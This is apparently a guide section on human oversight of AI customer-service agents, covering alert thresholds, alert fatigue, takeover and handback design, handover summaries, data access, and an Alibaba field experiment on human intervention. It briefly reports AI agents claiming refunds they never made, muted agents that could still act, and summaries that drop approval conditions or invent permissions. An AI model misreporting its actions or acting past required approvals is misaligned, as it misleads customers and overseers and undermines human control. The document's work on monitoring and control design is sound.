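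Most alerts compare a score with a threshold, and moving the threshold to reduce false alarms tends to increase missed problems, and vice versa. The strict, middle and loose settings here are all hypothetical.

| Setting | Recall | Fires on the rest | Alerts an hour | Precision | Missed an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 2% | 45 | 48% | 14 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 87 | 33% | 7 |
| Loose | 95% | 15% | 209 | 16% | 2 |

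Going from the middle setting to the loose one adds 122 alerts an hour and finds about five more conversations that need attention, or one for about every 23 extra alerts. If an overseer costs £24 an hour and needs a minute to check an alert, each extra conversation found costs roughly £9. The loose setting is worth it if stepping in saves more than £9 on average and somebody has time to check the alerts.

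*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to an AI agent that decides when to escalate, weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of human labour. It finds that some models are overconfident and others escalate cases they could have handled. A company that changes its model should therefore recheck its thresholds. It also makes sense to set a separate threshold for each trigger, with a low one for signs of despair and a high one for repeated questions about delivery.

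Advani measured this trade-off with a small statistical classifier trained to recognise false success. About 7% of the conversations it had to sort were false successes, and the rest were real successes.

| Share of conversations flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

The best of the second-model judges found only 13% of the false successes when it flagged 10% of conversations. The classifier is also much faster, taking about a millisecond per conversation where a judge takes four seconds. But it needs examples from the company's own work. A version trained on airline conversations did much worse on retail ones, and vice versa, until Advani added 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. All of these conversations were simulated and already finished, so the results for live alerts could be worse.

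Real sentiment alerts may be far worse than the hypothetical middle setting. Potteiger's negative label had a recall of 30% and flagged 7% of the well-rated conversations. If those rates held at the example centre, the label would produce 92 alerts an hour and find 11 of the 36 conversations that need a person, so only 12% of the alerts would be correct.

Combining triggers helps less than it seems to. Suppose two triggers each catch 60% of the conversations that need a person and fire on 5% of the others, and their errors are independent. Alerting when either fires would catch 84%, with about 144 alerts an hour. Requiring both would cut the alerts to 16 an hour but catch only 36%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a customer who has accepted a false answer will neither sound angry nor ask for a person, so a trigger for anger and a trigger for such requests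 would both miss the conversation.

Precision also falls as the AI agent improves, because fewer conversations need a person. If only 1% did and the alert stayed the same, it would fire 69 times an hour, and about six in seven of those alerts would be false alarms.

### A test with customers in distress

Missing a case is a nuisance for most kinds of alert, but it may be much worse when a customer is in distress, so the reported results for this group need a close look. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that the British bank NatWest developed for people reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. The agent asks questions and sorts each case into the right category. A separate component based on a language model checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable, and directs the customer elsewhere,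 for example to a specialist team's direct phone line.

Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall both above 90% for these handoffs but don't give exact figures. They tested the handoffs with a set of trigger phrases. They also used records and transcripts of real phone calls to build about 3,000 test cases around simulated customers, mainly to test how well the AI agent sorted cases.

These results are encouraging, but trigger phrases only test whether the software recognises the signs of distress its designers thought of. They don't measure how many real customers show distress in other ways, such as giving shorter answers or apologising for being a bother. A simulated customer based on a call transcript may also write differently from a frightened person typing on a phone.

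The precision figure depends on how common distress was in the test, which Atreya and colleagues don't report. If half of the test cases called for a handoff, precision and recall of 90% would mean the software also flagged 10% of the cases that didn't. At the example centre, where 3% of conversations need a person, the same software would catch 32 of the 36 and raise 116 false alarms, giving a precision of 22%. That might still be acceptable for customers in distress, but the company would need enough people to answer the alerts.

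The researchers also compared human ratings of the AI agent with ratings by a language model. The two agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and the potential for frustration. These were yes-or-no ratings, so two raters choosing at random would agree half the time. Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally difficult cases. A bank should probably have people check such cases before it relies on an automated score for them.

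### Alert fatigue

An overseer who sees two false alarms for every real problem may start to dismiss every alert. Alert fatigue means that people respond less to a type of alert the more often they see it. Most measurements of it come from hospitals, where software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites a study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. Another review, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, reports that the override rate for allergy alerts at two large academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

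A doctor who overrides an alert may be right to ignore it, so an override isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood-pressure alerts for kidney patients, users overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient, which are sensible responses if the users followed through. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends looking beyond the override rate to how many alerts people receive, how quickly they respond, why they dismiss them and what happens afterwards. A contact centre can collect most of this automatically if staff dismiss each alert with one click on a reason.

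Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, set out to test two possible causes of alert fatigue: having too much work to think about each alert, and getting used to seeing the same one. An overloaded overseer needs fewer conversations to watch, but if the overseer has grown used to a useless alert, somebody needs to fix or remove it.

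There is some evidence that people handle alerts less carefully when they get more of them. A study of British hospitals cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported less vigilance, than nurses with fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and looked at a single point in time, so it can't show that the alerts were the cause. Still, the example centre's middle setting would produce almost 700 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or about 140 each if five overseers shared them. Overseers would have less other work than nurses, but they are unlikely to read the last alert as carefully as the first.

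Staff sometimes deliberately switch alarms off rather than just ignoring them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of patient-monitoring alerts and found this in some of them. Thirty of the 48 reported mainly negative effects.

Removing poor alerts can help. One hospital in the drug-safety review had 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted the system more readily. If the redesign kept every useful alert, about a third of the remaining alerts were useful, which is roughly the precision of the example centre's middle setting.

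Alerts can also interrupt more important work. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and getting an alert about something else, which was not a priority then. In a contact centre, an alert about a delivery complaint might cover the screen while the overseer is writing to somebody in distress. Minor alerts should wait in the list, and several alerts about the same conversation should appear as one.

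Some hospital software learns from each doctor's past responses which alerts to suppress. Contact centres should be careful with this approach, because if overseers dismiss payout alerts only because they are tired of them, the software will learn to hide later ones, which may include a real theft.

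## Taking over a conversation with its history, and handing it back

While an overseer reads a flagged conversation, the AI agent keeps writing and acting. Suppose the customer with the returned shoes mentions halfway through her chat that her bank has cancelled her old card. The AI agent misses this and instructs the payment system to send the £60 to that card. Priya, an overseer, opens the chat and clicks "Take over".

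That click should make the software do six things, in this order:

1. Reserve the conversation for Priya.
2. Stop the AI agent's text or speech, and stop it from starting anything new in the company's systems.
3. Settle the actions already under way.
4. Connect Priya to the customer.
5. Tell the customer that a person has taken over.
6. Record who took control, when and why, along with the last message the customer received and the state of every action.

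The reservation comes first because the customer would have nobody to talk to if the AI agent stopped before a person held the conversation.

### Two speakers at once

Two overseers may respond to the same alert, and products handle this differently. According to Avaya's *Barging into an interaction*, only one supervisor can barge into a conversation, and only after observing it or coaching the worker. Google Cloud lets several supervisors barge into the same call or chat, which may help with training but is risky for a takeover. UltraCart shows the avatars of other supervisors who have whispered to the AI agent in the last five minutes, and advises against taking over at the same time. A colleague who has only been reading wouldn't appear, so two supervisors could still take over at once. A safer design checks that the conversation is free and enters Priya's name in a single operation, so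 that anyone who clicks a moment later is refused and shown her name.

The AI agent can also keep replying while a person is handling the chat. The messaging platform respond.io announced in *AI Agent* that one click now stops the AI agent and lets a person continue, with "no mixed replies". According to an earlier comment on the same page, taking over a chat did not reassign it, so the list still showed the AI agent as its owner unless somebody changed the name by hand.

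Silencing an AI agent is easier than stopping it. *Building a Real-Time Supervisor Dashboard for AI Voice Agents* (Tarzalt, 2024) describes a system whose takeover button only mutes the agent's audio. The agent keeps listening, composing replies and turning them into speech. Tarzalt says he would do this differently. A muted agent could presumably still issue a refund, so muting isn't enough for one that can act in company systems.

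Even with a proper stop, a reply the AI agent wrote before the click may still arrive in the second or so after it. To block late messages and instructions, each conversation can have a counter that goes up by one at every change of control. Every message or instruction includes the counter's value from when the AI agent began working on it. If the counter goes from 4 to 5 when Priya takes over, the chat channel and the payment system reject anything that still carries a 4.

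Sometimes a person takes over when the customer has already read half of the AI's reply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that runs AI agents, notes that a retried answer can repeat or contradict text already on the screen. A person's reply can do the same, so Priya needs to see exactly where the text stopped. On the phone, the software usually produces words faster than it can speak them, so the transcript may include a sentence that the caller never heard.

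A customer's message can also get lost during the switch. If she writes about the cancelled card at the moment of the takeover, the message may go to an AI agent that has stopped replying and never appear on Priya's screen. To prevent this, the software should store every message in one shared record before passing it on, and mark the ones that nobody has answered.

Tarzalt's first version kept no record of the conversation for supervisors, so a supervisor who joined a live call had to ask what the customer's problem was. He then added a store that gives supervisors the whole transcript when they join. The AI agent resends the full history to the store with each new message. Tarzalt considers this wasteful, but it repairs any gaps. A system that sends only new messages should number them so that a missing one is obvious.

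### Actions already under way

What should happen to the £60 depends on how far the refund has got when Priya clicks.

| State of the action | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| The AI agent has chosen it but not sent the instruction | Cancel it |
| The payment system has the instruction but hasn't answered | Find out the result, and block a second refund meanwhile |
| The payment system has confirmed it | Show it as done and let Priya decide whether to reverse it |
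| Some steps in a linked series are complete | Finish the series or undo it |

The most dangerous state is when an instruction has been sent but no reply has arrived. Suppose the payment system has paid the £60 but its reply got lost. Priya sees no refund, issues one herself, and the company pays £120. Hall (2026), in *The human-in-the-loop (HITL) pattern for voice agents*, a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, recommends idempotency keys here, which are unique references attached to actions. If the same key arrives twice, the payment system returns the first result instead of paying again.

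The key works only if the AI agent's refund and Priya's refund share it. If her refund screen generates a new key with each click, the payment system will treat her refund as a separate one. The key should come from something that identifies the item being refunded, such as the return number for the shoes. A rule that total refunds on an order can't exceed its price is a useful backstop.

Cancelling an action is sometimes unsafe. If the AI agent is closing an account and moving the balance elsewhere, stopping between the two steps could leave the customer unable to reach her money. The company should decide in advance, for each type of action, whether to finish, cancel or reverse it during a takeover, because an overseer has no time to work this out during a chat. (Reversing an error discovered days later is a separate job.) In Priya's case, it is probably best to wait for the payment system's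 answer and promise the customer an update, since the bank may send the money back.

UltraCart recommends listening before taking over and suggests that 30 seconds is often enough to tell whether a takeover is needed. That is sensible when a conversation is repeating itself, but too slow when the AI agent is about to send a payment. A separate button that stops the agent from taking actions but lets it keep talking would give the overseer time to read the conversation.

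### Announced and immediate takeover

UltraCart's voice product offers both kinds of takeover. In the announced version, the AI agent tells the caller that a person is joining and then disconnects, which takes a few seconds. In the immediate version, it disconnects without warning, and the caller next hears whatever is on the supervisor's line. UltraCart suggests keeping the immediate version for cases such as an aggressive caller or sensitive content.

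An announcement gives the caller time to adjust and the overseer time to read. But it keeps the AI agent on the line a little longer and relies on the agent to leave when told. If the agent is still there after about 14 seconds, UltraCart lets the supervisor keep waiting or force it off. That is a long time if the agent is giving dangerous advice, and the agent shouldn't be able to take any further action while the supervisor waits.

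The company can avoid most of this trade-off by having the software announce the takeover instead of the AI agent. The software immediately cuts the agent off and sends a fixed message or plays a recorded one: "Priya, a member of our team, is taking over. She needs a moment to read what you've written." The customer still gets an explanation, and the company doesn't have to rely on a misbehaving agent to give it.

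Announcing the takeover matters for different reasons on the phone and in chat. A caller notices the new voice but may take an unexplained silence to mean that the line has failed. A chat customer may not notice the change, and may keep writing short, simple sentences for a machine or hold back something she would tell a person.

In chat, an overseer can read while the customer types, and can handle more than one conversation. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) notes that text workers use the pauses in one conversation to help somebody else, although this changes the pace and therefore the length of the service. A call takes all of the overseer's attention. According to *Supervisor Actions*, NICE CXone lets a supervisor monitor only one call at a time, as does Webex, and UltraCart doesn't let a supervisor listen to a call while on another one. An overseer who takes over a call therefore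 stops watching the others, and somebody else has to cover them.

### When nobody is free

At the example centre, where a conversation needs a person about every 100 seconds, all the overseers will sometimes be busy when the next one arrives.

Converso's *Human handover* describes a system in which the AI agent unassigns itself when it passes on a chat, and the software notifies every worker. If nobody has taken the chate after 120 seconds, the customer gets a form for leaving contact details. The form is better than an endless queue, but the customer presumably gets no replies for the first two minutes and may leave without filling it in. Customers can abandon a text queue silently, as *The Co-Production of Service* points out, so the next free worker may spend time replying to someone who has already left.

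It would be better for the AI agent to keep the conversation until a person accepts it. Until then, it could answer factual questions and collect details, but not make promises or touch the customer's account. If the conversation was escalated because the AI agent has been giving false answers, it shouldn't do even this, and the customer should get a fixed message and a time for a callback.

The time given in a waiting message has to be right. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that, in an overload test of its authors' own software, the screen showed a stopping time five to six minutes later than when the system actually gave up. A contact centre should test its waiting messages on a busy day. The paper also requires a plain final message that states the next step and confirms that the system has saved the user's work. Such a message would suit a customer who has just spent ten minutes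 explaining a problem.

The opposite failure occurs when a supervisor tries to join a call that has already ended. Two days after Tarzalt's dashboard went live, it listed 23 active calls, but only three were still in progress. The others had ended hours before, but their AI agents had crashed and never reported it. Supervisors clicked into these calls and wondered why nobody was talking. Tarzalt fixed this by having the call server report the end of each call independently of the AI agent.

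### What the overseer needs to see

Once connected, Priya needs the interaction history, which should have five parts:

- **The transcript**, with times, and with a mark wherever a takeover cut off a message.
- **A log of the AI agent's actions and their results.** These would expose a false success, such as a refund that the AI agent reported but never made.
- **The sources it used**, such as the refund policy and its date, so that Priya can spot an out-of-date one.
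- **The identity checks**, including what the customer supplied and what it matched. An order number and a postcode may be enough to discuss a pair of shoes, but not to change the account that receives a seller's income.
- **Earlier contacts.** A customer writing for the third time about the same £60 needs a different answer from one writing for the first time.

Hall proposes that every escalation include an "evidence pack" with a summary, the transcript, the customer's intent, extracted details such as account numbers, a sentiment assessment, policy flags and relevant history. The list has no separate entry for the results of completed actions. A company that adopts it should add one, because that record would stop Priya from paying twice.

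A person who takes over a conversation may receive its history without understanding it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at the documentation for Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom Fin and Salesforce Agentforce, which pass on the conversation history or a summary of it. None of the documentation described a test of whether the receiving person had understood. Priya can check her own understanding by opening with a restatement: "You returned the shoes, and you need the £60 to go to a new card. Is that right?" This takes one message, and the customer can correct her before she acts.

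### How long the history takes to read

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), an analysis of 190 studies. At that speed, a human agent taking over a conversation needs about 50 seconds to read a 200-word history. The customer has been getting replies from the AI agent within a few seconds, so after 50 seconds of silence she may well think nobody is there.

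Many histories are longer. In the customer-service chats studied in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), the median length was 381 words, which would take about 95 seconds to read. If overseers at the example centre read that much for each of the 36 conversations an hour that need a person, the reading alone would take 57 minutes of every hour.

On a call, someone may have to say the history aloud. Hall describes a LiveKit transfer process in which the software puts the caller on hold while an AI agent briefs the supervisor in a separate audio room. The supervisor then joins the caller and the AI agents leave. Brysbaert puts reading aloud at 183 words a minute, so a 200-word briefing would keep the caller on hold for about 66 seconds.

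Telling overseers to read faster won't help much. Brysbaert found no evidence that people can switch between different reading speeds, apart from switching between reading and scanning. An overseer in a hurry will scan, so the company has to either give her something shorter to read or arrange the history so that she can find what she needs by scanning.

### Can a summary replace the transcript?

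The obvious way to shorten the history is to have a language model summarise it. Zhou, Li and colleagues tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, 300 of them from customer service, in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026). They listed the key facts in each conversation, about ten for a typical customer-service chat, and checked how many appeared in the summary. They also checked whether the conversation supported each fact stated in the summary.

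In customer service, the models' summaries included between 64.1% and 91.5% of the key facts. With ten key facts in a chat, the best model would leave out about one and the worst three or four. The conversation supported between 92.6% and 96.3% of the facts the summaries stated. If each summary states ten facts, each fact has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, about 40% of summaries will contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in the harder conversations, which would make the true share lower.

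Newer models may do better. A better prompt might also help, since Zhou and colleagues simply asked each model to summarise the conversation. Models that reason step by step before answering kept more of the key facts than similar models that don't, but their summaries were no more accurate.

In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), human annotators looked for errors in 192 summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant. They found invented or distorted content in 70.3% of the summaries. This strict count includes small changes of meaning, and the summaries all came from one older model, Llama 3.3, so the figure is weak evidence about the products on sale now. The kinds of error are more informative. 29.7% of the summaries left out at least one whole turn, usually from the middle of the conversation, which is where the shoe customer mentioned her cancelled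 card.

Another 20.8% presented something a speaker had said as a fact. One of Ramnath and colleagues' examples is a summary in which the assistant "began looking up a recipe", when the summarising model could only know that the assistant had said so. The contact-centre version would be "The AI agent refunded £60". An overseer who trusts that sentence will close the chat, and the customer will be back in a week. (These categories overlap, so one summary can have several errors.)

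Summaries can also include emotions the customer never expressed. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) found that some summaries by two small models described an error's negative emotional impact on the user when the dialogue showed no such impact. An overseer who reads such a summary may open with an apology that confuses the customer.

A second model can't yet check the summary reliably. The four models that Ramnath and colleagues tested mostly scored between 60% and 70% at detecting invented or distorted content, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A summary still helps the overseer navigate a long conversation, provided each sentence links to the message it is based on. The overseer shouldn't pay, refuse or promise anything based on the summary alone.

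### Ten seconds' worth of text

If the overseer is meant to reply within about ten seconds, she has time to read about 40 words first, which is enough to cover the things she could get wrong in her first message.

| Line on the screen | Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Can the £60 go to my new card? | The customer's last unanswered message |
| Pending action | £60 refund to old card, 20 seconds ago, no answer | Action log |
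| Promised | Money within five days | The AI agent's message, with a link |
| Identity | Order number and postcode match | Record of checks |

Including the labels, the text is 33 words long and takes about eight seconds to read. The open question comes first because the customer is waiting for an answer, and the pending action comes next because it may change that answer. A language model is needed only to find the promise. The other lines come from records or from the customer's own words, so an error in the summary can't affect them.

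The last few messages should come below these lines, then the summary, the full transcript and the earlier contacts. Priya can send her restatement after eight seconds and keep reading while the customer answers. She should read the whole transcript before she decides a dispute or changes a payout account. If the customer is in distress, she should reply first and read afterwards.

### Handing the conversation back

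After Priya has dealt with the card, the AI agent can take over again if the customer only wants to know the shop's opening hours. Products handle this step differently. Chatbase's *Takeover* describes a one-way arrangement in which the conversation becomes a help-desk ticket and the person handles the rest. In Tarzalt's system, the supervisor unmutes the AI agent, which has been listening throughout. Hall has the person leave the call and the AI agent resume after a check that no other person is still on the line, since otherwise two speakers could end up in the conversation again.

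With Converso, a worker can assign the chat back to the AI agent or close it. If the worker closes it, the customer's next message starts a new conversation with the AI agent. If the worker promised in the old chat to answer by Friday and the customer writes again on Saturday, the AI agent may not have access to that promise. The company should store promises in the customer's record so that they are available in every later conversation.

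The AI agent also needs an accurate record of which of its own words the customer received. If it kept composing replies while muted, its context may contain unsent drafts. It could later refer back to an explanation the customer never received, so the software should delete these drafts before the agent resumes.

Passing on a promise is hard because summaries tend to weaken its conditions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handovers between AI agents in invented office tasks. One agent correctly identified what had to happen before an action, such as a security review before sending a file. Another step turned this into a handover note, and a separate agent acted on the note. In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval, but only as a formality, and the next agent tried to send the file.

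Sun and colleagues then took a set of damaged notes and repaired them by adding four fields: an explicit stop, the condition that lifts it, who can resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. The share of runs in which the AI agent chose a forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero. When they left out only the explicit stop, it was 7.0%, and when they left out any one of the other fields it stayed at zero. Priya's note could follow the same pattern:

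- **Stop:** Do not issue another refund for this order.
- **Until:** The bank returns the first £60.
- **Who decides:** Priya.
- **Meanwhile:** Tell the customer that she will hear from us by Friday.

The 85.2% is probably higher than it would be in a contact centre, because the receiving agents had instructions to treat the note as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding. The repair is still worth adopting because it takes little effort. Telling the receiving agent to check for authorisation also worked, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6%, but it left the notes as damaged as before, so the next human or AI to read them would face the same problem. As with approval gates, the payment system itself should also block a second refund.

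Handover summaries can also contain rules that nobody made. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied summaries that AI agents wrote for their successors in simulated tasks. With two openly available models, 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction that the record did not support, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. These rates are low, but an invented permission to issue a credit could be expensive. Many of the invented restrictions seem to have come from a vague line in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% in a new set of tasks.

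*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) compared handover reports written by people with reports generated by software. Thirteen students played a ten-minute game in which they ran errands for patients, then wrote a report for whoever would continue it. Software generated reports from the game's log alone and from the log and the student's report together. The researchers estimated that the combined report would save a successor over three times as much searching as the student's own. The reports generated from the log alone contained almost no false information but missed what the patients had said. The students' reports contained many errors of memory, but about a third of their content was advice and strategy that the log did not contain.

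For a contact centre, this suggests that software should fill in the actions and their results, while Priya adds what she promised and why. With an older model, Bishop and colleagues had to reconcile the two accounts in a structured way first, because giving the model both accounts without this step produced about four times as much false information. A newer model did about as well without it. The evidence is limited because no second player tried to continue any of the games.

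The customer should also be told that the AI agent is back. She has just been talking to a person, so it is no longer obvious that she is dealing with an AI.

### Who may see the history, and for how long

A full history helps the overseer, but it also exposes a customer's address, payments and perhaps a bereavement to somebody who may not need to know. Products differ in who they give access to. In UltraCart, administrators and supervisors can read live transcripts, listen and take over, while ordinary users can't open the screen. Only administrators can change the AI agents. Converso puts all the AI agent's conversations in the team's shared inbox. Google Cloud requires three access roles for its monitoring desktop. One of them, Viewer, is a general role that also lets its holder read much else in the same project, so a company should check what it exposes.

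The software also has to verify a supervisor's identity. Tarzalt's prototype accepted instructions to the AI agent from anyone in the call whose username began with "supervisor_". He warns that this isn't fit for production. An outsider who got into the call with such a username could have told the AI agent what to say to the customer.

A reasonable arrangement gives overseers access in stages. The list of alerts shows only the reason for each alert and the pending action. Opening a conversation reveals the transcript, with card numbers and identity documents hidden. Earlier contacts appear only after a takeover, or when the overseer gives a reason for needing them, and the software records each time someone opens them. The stages shouldn't slow an emergency response, so an overseer should be able to open everything with one click and explain afterwards.

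If Priya writes "possible fraud, checking with security" in a handover note that goes into the AI agent's context, the agent may repeat it to the customer. Suspicions belong in a record that the AI agent can't read, and the note should contain only an instruction such as "make no changes to this account".

The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as its purpose requires, but it sets no fixed period. The AI Act's six-month minimum for automatic logs covers only high-risk systems, so most contact centres have to choose a period themselves. It makes sense to set a separate period for each kind of record. If customers can dispute a payment for four months, the company needs to keep the action log and the identity checks for at least that long. It may be able to delete a voice recording much sooner, and a record of who took over, when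 and why can leave out most of the customer's details.

Deleting records too early also causes problems. Tarzalt's dashboard shows the AI agent's internal events live, including the actions it starts and their results, but doesn't store them, so somebody investigating a wrong refund the next day would have to look elsewhere. To delete a conversation, the company also has to find the copies in summaries, whispers, handover notes and the AI agent's stored context. A customer who asks for her data under the GDPR may be entitled to those copies too, so overseers should write their notes assuming she will read them.

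## When stepping in helps: the Alibaba field experiment

Even an overseer who takes over promptly and reads the history can leave the customer unhappy. The best evidence on when this happens comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, by Yiwei Wang, Chuan Zhu and colleagues, compares customers who started with the AI agent with similar customers who dealt with a person throughout.

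### How the experiment worked

Taobao had about 38,000 customer service workers in 2024, all of them remote gig workers. That August, Alibaba randomly selected 647 of them and randomly assigned them to two groups. For two weeks, everyone handled all their own chats. Then, from 15 to 31 August, 302 of them also supervised the AI agent while the other 345 carried on as before. The two periods produced 680,676 chats. Wang and colleagues compared how much each group's daily results changed between the two periods. This removes the effects of lasting differences between workers and of anything that affected everyone on the same day.

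Only 39,432 of the chats, or 5.8%, were about standardised issues that the AI agent could handle. Alibaba's software labelled these "AI-eligible" in both groups, so the researchers could compare those that began with the AI agent to those that people handled alone. By a rough calculation, about three of the 45 chats a supervising worker had in a working day were the AI agent's. Workers usually had about three chats of any kind open at once, so supervision was much closer than it would be with one person watching 120 chats.

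Two algorithms monitored the AI agent's chats. One looked for wording that suggested frustration or another negative emotion. The other checked whether the customer's request had changed or moved beyond the standard issues. When either detected a problem, the software transferred the chat to the supervising worker. Workers could also take over on their own initiative.

The pay rule may have affected how hard workers tried. For chats that the AI agent couldn't handle, Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, multiplied by a quality bonus. For eligible chats, pay depended on the number of chats, whether the AI agent or a person handled them. Wang and colleagues mention no quality bonus for these chats. If there was none, a worker who spent ten minutes calming an angry customer earned no more for that chat than one who let the AI agent finish.

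The experiment's main outcomes were how long a chat lasted, how the customer rated it from 1 to 5, and whether the customer contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. The average chat took 462 seconds. Customers rated 17% of chats, with an average score of 3.57, and 43% of chats led to a repeat contact.

### Faster chats and lower ratings

| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
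|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Eligible for the AI agent | −15% | No clear change | −0.41 |
| Handled wholly by people | −2% | No clear change | +0.09 |

(Wang and colleagues analyse the logarithm of duration and read the results as percentages. This works for small changes but not for large ones, so the durations here are converted.)

A manager who looked only at the first row would conclude that the AI agent made service slightly faster with no drawbacks. Eligible chats are so few that their lower ratings barely change the average.

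The AI agent may well have left a few more problems unsolved than people did. Among eligible chats, repeat contacts rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

### Results by type of escalation

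To find out where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the AI agent's chats with similar chats handled entirely by people. They then grouped the pairs by what had happened in the AI agent's chat.

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 (44%) | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 (9%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
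| Takeover by the worker's own choice | 1,362 (12%) | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 (35%) | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

In a technical escalation, the software found that the request was beyond the AI agent's abilities. Customers in this group, the largest, waited longer but ended up about as satisfied as those who had a person from the start. This is good evidence that a person can make up for what an AI agent can't do.

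In an emotional escalation, the software called in a human because a customer showed frustration or doubts about the service. These chats took one and a half times as long as the chats they were matched with, got much lower ratings and led to more repeat contacts. Wang and colleagues conclude that human intervention is much less effective once a customer is upset.

The comparison doesn't measure how much the workers helped. The matched customers never dealt with the AI agent, so the loss of 0.93 points includes any harm the agent did before a worker stepped in. To measure the workers' effect, Alibaba would have had to leave some equally frustrated customers with the agent, which it didn't do. If those customers' ratings had fallen by two points, for example, the workers would have recovered about half of the loss.

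The matching also has limits. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the two groups, but not chats to types of escalation, so the researchers matched chats on the kind of issue, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, as scored by a language model. The matched chats look similar on all of these, but the matching can't identify which customers served by people would have become frustrated with an AI agent. Some customers in the emotional group would probably have been unhappy with anyone, while their matches are a more typical mix of customers. The true effect of starting with the AI agent is therefore probably smaller than 0.93 points for these customers.

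There are also few ratings. The emotional comparison uses 446, including those from the matched chats, and the comparison for the workers' own takeovers uses 418.

### Does it help to step in early?

Wang and colleagues think timing mainly explains the difference between these groups. Emotional escalations tended to come late, after the customer's messages had become more negative, while technical escalations and workers' own takeovers came much earlier. Judging by the averages, the AI agent had about seven exchanges with the customer before an emotional escalation and about three before a technical one.

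The effects of late intervention and customer anger are hard to separate here, because the sentiment algorithm can react only after a customer has shown frustration. Takeovers that workers chose to make are a better test, since a worker could act on an early sign. Customers in this group lost 0.52 rating points instead of 0.93, but with so few ratings the difference could be due to chance.

It could also come from a different mix of problems. Alibaba didn't record why workers took over, and Wang and colleagues' reading of the chats suggests both technical and emotional reasons. If 56% of these chats were like the emotional escalations and 44% like the technical ones, the average loss would be 0.52 points even if stepping in early made no difference.

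The result for repeat contacts is harder to explain by the same mix, which would have raised them by about 3.5 percentage points. Instead, they seem to have fallen by 3.2 points. This is the experiment's best evidence for early takeover, but it is weakened because workers chose which chats to take over and probably picked the ones they could fix. To measure how much timing matters, a company could randomly vary how easily the sentiment alert triggers and compare the results.

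For now, it is reasonable to encourage early takeovers, because they made chats only about 10% longer than matched chats, compared with 50% for emotional escalations.

### Less effort for angry customers

After stepping in on an emotional escalation, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered poorer solutions, according to a language model's scores of their messages. They took the initiative, for example by explaining something unprompted or following up, in 44% of emotional chats and 58% of technical ones. Their empathy scores were about the same in both.

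Wang and colleagues suggest "learned helplessness" as an explanation, meaning that people give up after concluding that their actions make no difference. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around, so they put in less effort.

Nobody measured what the workers believed, and the results could have more ordinary explanations. Angry customers may end the chat sooner, leaving less time for messages. A worker may have fewer questions to ask if the AI agent has already asked them. The researchers also told the language model to give low scores when a chat contained little evidence of effort, so shorter chats would tend to score worse. Two people who rated 500 of the chats agreed with the model more than 90% of the time, but they followed the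 same scoring rules.

Workers' share of the exchanges was 43% in emotional escalations and 65% in technical ones. Wang and colleagues count the smaller share as another sign of low effort, but it would be smaller even if workers tried just as hard, because the AI agent had already taken up more of the conversation. Workers also replied more slowly after emotional escalations, but only by about a second on average, which is within the margin of error.

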